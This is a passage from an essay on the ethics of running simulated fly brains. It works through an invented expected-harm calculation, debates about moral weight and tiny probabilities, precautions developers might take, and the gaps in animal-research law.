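The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long set a lower bar, arguing that we should give at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. For the sake of argument, they count one in a thousand as non-negligible, though they would set the threshold much lower themselves. They compare the risk of harming such a being to drunk driving, which is wrong even though any particular trip will probably end safely. They wrote about future AI systems, but their reasoning applies to any being.

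Giving a being consideration means asking whether a decision could harm it, and the harm may be too small or too unlikely to change the decision. Sebo and Long describe two ways to take a risk into account. On a precautionary approach, we assume the harm will happen and ask whether the benefits outweigh it. On an expected-value approach, we multiply the size of the harm by its probability.

### An expected-harm calculation

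Suppose a developer puts a game online in which a simulated fly gets a punishment signal whenever it takes damage. Players start 10,000 runs, and in each run the signal is on for ten minutes in total. If the fly feels anything, assume it is distressed whenever the signal is on. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that living flies feel | 0.2 |
| Chance that software can have such feelings, if flies do | 0.5 |
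| Chance that this model keeps what matters, if both of those are true | 0.001 |
| Badness of a minute of fly distress, compared with a minute of human distress | 0.01 |
| Number of runs | 10,000 |
| Minutes of distress in each run | 10 |

The expected harm is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000 × 10 = 0.1 minutes,

or six seconds of human distress.

The six seconds of distress is an average over possible outcomes, not the likely result. The first three numbers multiply to a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model feels. Because every run uses the same model, very likely either all the runs contain distress or none do. If they all do, the harm equals 1,000 minutes of human distress, or nearly 17 hours.

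The three rules lead to different conclusions about this game. Under Sebo and Long's one-in-a-thousand threshold, the developer could ignore the risk. If she took the precautionary approach anyway, she would have to weigh 17 hours of distress against the players' fun. Applying Sandberg's rule to such a rough model would mean treating it as a living fly. That in effect raises the second and third chances to 1, so the expected harm would be 200 minutes.

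The third chance is probably the hardest to estimate. If it were 0.5, as it might be for a far better copy, the expected harm would rise from six seconds to 50 minutes. If it were one in a million, the harm would fall to six thousandths of a second. Changing this one guess can therefore change the result by a factor of 500,000.

### How people arrive at a moral weight

The 0.01 in the table also needs a justification. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of how intense various animals' pleasures and pains could be compared with ours. Its researchers searched the scientific literature for dozens of traits that might be linked to the intensity of feeling, used several models to turn the findings into numbers, and combined the results. The middle estimate for black soldier flies was about 0.013, but the estimates ranged from zero to about 0.2.

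A made-up example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose there are 50 traits on the list, people have all of them, and studies have found 10 in flies. Counting traits gives a fly a weight of 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. Counting neurons gives it about 140,000 ÷ 86 billion, or 0.0000016. The ordinary average of the two is 0.1. Another standard average, the square root of their product, is about 0.0006. The researcher has to choose between these two averages and can't find out which is right by experimenting on flies.

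She also has to decide how to treat a trait that nobody has looked for in flies. Treating it as absent would give a low weight to any animal that scientists have neglected. Some published weights already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing, so multiplying them by the probability that it feels something would count the same doubt twice.

### Tiny probabilities and invented numbers

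Even a tiny chance of a harm can outweigh everything else if the harm is large enough. If a data centre ran the fly game 100 billion times, the expected harm would be a million minutes of human distress, or nearly two years, although the chance that any fly felt anything would still be 1 in 10,000. Many people think it would be absurd to let such a remote possibility decide what we do.

One approach is to ignore chances below some threshold. Philosophers who accept this have put the threshold anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion, so most of them would not ignore the risk from the fly game. A threshold can also lead people to ignore a serious risk when it is divided among many of them. Suppose a thousand developers each build a different program, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of causing great suffering. With a threshold of one in a thousand, every developer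 could ignore the risk, yet there would be a 39% chance that at least one program caused such suffering.

Living insects raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider what follows if moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive, so together they would count for at least as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it.

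They also object that people who are told to be cautious still don't know which mistake to avoid. Someone who worries most about suffering will restrict an activity until there is good evidence that it is harmless, while someone who worries most about liberty will allow it until there is good evidence of harm. This is a strong objection to banning fly simulations or requiring a licence for each one, but a weak objection to leaving a punishment signal out of a game, because that restricts hardly anybody.

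The calculation can be useful even though multiplying six made-up numbers produces another made-up number. We can work backwards from a given amount of harm to the chance it would require. If the other inputs stay the same, the third chance would have to be 0.6 for the 10,000 runs to be as bad as an hour of human distress. Someone who is sure that the chance is far below 0.6 can conclude that the runs are less bad than that hour, without choosing an exact figure. Multiplying also shows which guess matters most and so where more research would help.

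A more serious problem is that the developer assumes in her calculation that the signal would feel bad. We can't tell how a signal feels from its sign, as Tomasik's pole-balancing program showed, so she is also guessing whether she is multiplying a harm or a benefit.

### Motives and respect

Some reasons for care don't depend on how likely the fly is to feel. A principle called "Do no harm for goods" forbids risking harm to a being for someone else's enjoyment or for knowledge alone. Its main example is the worm *C. elegans*. The principle has no minimum probability, so it applies whether the chance that the worm can suffer is one in two or one in a million.

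The argument for requiring a good reason to risk causing suffering relies on examples. Suppose you meet a stranger who is deliberately damaging some worms, and you ask why. "It will amuse some people I know" seems a poor answer, and so does "nobody has tried this exact test before". The stranger would have a better answer if the test could prevent more suffering than it might cause. Similarly, driving fast enough to put pedestrians at slight risk can be justified if you're taking an injured person to hospital, but not if you're doing it for the thrill.

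This principle would rule out punishing a simulated fly for fun. It could allow a simulation of seizures if the research was likely to relieve enough illness. But it seems too strict. Driving to a party puts pedestrians at some risk for the sake of enjoyment, and few people think that is wrong. A defender could reply that the party relieves boredom or loneliness, which are bad in themselves. But a game in which people punish a simulated fly also relieves boredom, so the principle would then forbid very little. A weaker version is more believable, in which a better purpose can justify more risk and amusement can't justify much.

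Webb thinks people owe the fly connectome some respect because it came from a living animal, and because there is a small chance that sentient software will one day descend from it. He finds it ironic that, in the version of the fly that plays Super Mario 64, Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its own connectome. He eats meat and accepts animal experiments, but he thinks he should be grateful for the meat. He would like people to begin practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness towards the connectome in small ways.

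His point about descent, which he calls highly speculative, is weak, because descending from single-celled organisms gives us no reason to be grateful to bacteria. His worry that disrespect could become a habit is more plausible, but nobody has shown that teasing a virtual fly makes people crueller to anything else. The person who built the flies a heaven responded with sympathy.

Twelve days before Webb's essay, Mineault published his flat denial that virtual fly brains are conscious. He was answering people uneasy about the demonstrations, including a Reddit user who thought programmers were torturing the virtual fly. He replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that no torment was going on. He pointed out that most of the projects whose code he could find don't demonstrate a full loop from sensing to movement.

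Mineault's technical points are a good reason to make the third chance in the calculation very small, but not zero, because nobody knows which details of a fly's brain a copy would need in order to feel. Webb's argument doesn't depend on a higher chance, since he also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. Both writers think people should carry on experimenting. They disagree mainly about tone. Mineault sees the jokes, which included turning the fly into a cryptocurrency trader, mostly as good publicity for neuroscience, while Webb sees them as a failure to take the animal seriously.

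### What a developer can do

Not starting the program is the only way to avoid the risk completely, but it also gives up whatever good the program might do, including any pleasure the fly might have. After Eon's announcement, people asked online whether running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions would make the world better. It might, if the flies could feel and the conditions suited them. But a developer who can't tell whether her flies would be happy or miserable has little reason to create millions of them for their own sake. She has more reason to run a few for research, because even a modest scientific benefit would outweigh the small expected harm from today's models.

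If she starts the program, she can leave out inputs that might hurt. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or build them without pain systems. Disconnecting the neurons that make the fly jump away from heat would only hide any pain, just as a paralysing drug would hide the pain of a patient who was still awake. Silencing the cells that detect heat damage is safer, because the signal then never reaches the rest of the brain. But it would defeat the purpose of a study of injury, and it wouldn't prevent distress caused by faults in the model, such as a runaway loop of firing.

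Some people feel uneasy about making an animal that can't feel pain. In *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, Savulescu thinks that taking away an existing animal's ability to feel pain harms it if its life is then worse, for example because it injures itself. In his view, creating a different animal that never had the ability doesn't harm any particular animal, though it may still make the world worse. A simulated fly gives even less cause for concern, because the developer can make sure that nothing in its world injures it.

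Saving a snapshot makes it possible to continue the fly's life later, but does not undo any pain it has already felt. A snapshot that records a moment of distress can even add to the danger, because anyone who gets hold of the file can restart that moment as often as they like. A careful developer would therefore save snapshots from calm periods and delete those from bad ones, unless she needed them to find out what went wrong.

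Stopping the run prevents any further pain, but also any further pleasure. The person running the simulation could decide beforehand when to stop it, for example if activity in the model went far outside the range that researchers have recorded in healthy flies. That wouldn't reliably detect distress, but it would catch some of the faults most likely to cause distress of a kind that no living fly experiences. If nothing had gone wrong and she wanted her laptop back, she could save a snapshot first. For today's models that would be an easy courtesy, but it would be hard to argue that she had to do it.

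### Simulations that spare living animals

The case for running simulations is stronger when they replace experiments on living animals. Researchers commonly follow the three Rs, which Savulescu summarises as replacing sentient animals with other models where possible, reducing the number used, and refining methods so that animals suffer less. An emulation seems a perfect replacement, but IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a notice of a talk by Sandberg, raises the possibility that an experiment too painful for a living animal is also too painful for its emulation.

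Virtual experiments may also involve many more animals. Harvard Political Review reported that researchers could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Suppose *n* runs replace each living fly and every run imitates the same procedure. Using the simulation reduces the expected suffering if

n × (chance that software can feel) × (chance that the model keeps what matters) < 1.

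The chance that flies feel and the moral weight of a fly affect both sides of the comparison equally, so a laboratory can make this choice without settling either. With the invented chances of 0.5 and 0.001, the simulation is better as long as fewer than 2,000 runs replace each fly. For a much more faithful model, with chances of 0.5 and 0.5, it is better only if fewer than four runs replace each fly.

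A rough model is unlikely to suffer, but it can't replace living flies in research that depends on what it leaves out. A model accurate enough to replace them is also more likely to feel. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also said that building accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on living ones. Those experiments could still be worthwhile if many laboratories shared the finished model, because each laboratory would then need fewer animals.

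Savulescu suggests testing the rules for animal research by imagining that you might be reincarnated either as a person who benefits from it or as one of the animals. From that position, he would want each animal's basic needs met and a reasonable chance that the research would help people. The test is harder to apply to simulations because nobody can imagine life as something that has no experiences. We can use it to decide how to treat a simulated fly only if we know that the fly feels.

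### What the law covers

Animal-research laws generally cover neither living flies nor simulated ones. The American Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that it doesn't even protect rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most. The European Union's directive on research animals and the British law on scientific procedures protect living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects. These laws concern biological animals, so they don't apply to a program.

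Chomanski worries less about creating emulations than about the power other people would have over them. He imagines a genie who can save some dying stray kittens, but only by giving them to families as pets. Saving them this way would be fine if everyone were reliably kind, but wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, it depends on whether institutions can give selfish people reasons to behave well. He thinks the same is true of emulated animals.

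He doubts that extending existing protections would be enough. Some scholars say the Animal Welfare Act is poorly enforced, and there is little solid evidence that research review boards protect the subjects of experiments. For humanlike emulations, he proposes a market in which they could pay competing agencies to protect them. Emulated animals such as flies couldn't sign contracts or report poor service, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but he acknowledges that it would also give them a financial interest in abuse occurring. He suggests that developers' liability insurers might help limit this problem.

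Lawsuits would work poorly while nobody knows whether simulations feel, because a court would have to decide whether the fly had suffered. Birch's licences avoid this problem because a code of practice can ban procedures without proof that they hurt. Chomanski worries that officials might grant licences to suit powerful interests instead of protecting emulations. That is a good reason to make licensing decisions public, but not to prefer lawsuits.

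Neither proposal would do much about hobbyists. Chomanski expects creating emulations to take so many staff and resources that it would be hard to keep secret. Today's fly models are much simpler and don't need that many staff or resources. Anyone can download the male fly's connectome for free, and no inspector could check what people do with it on their own laptops.
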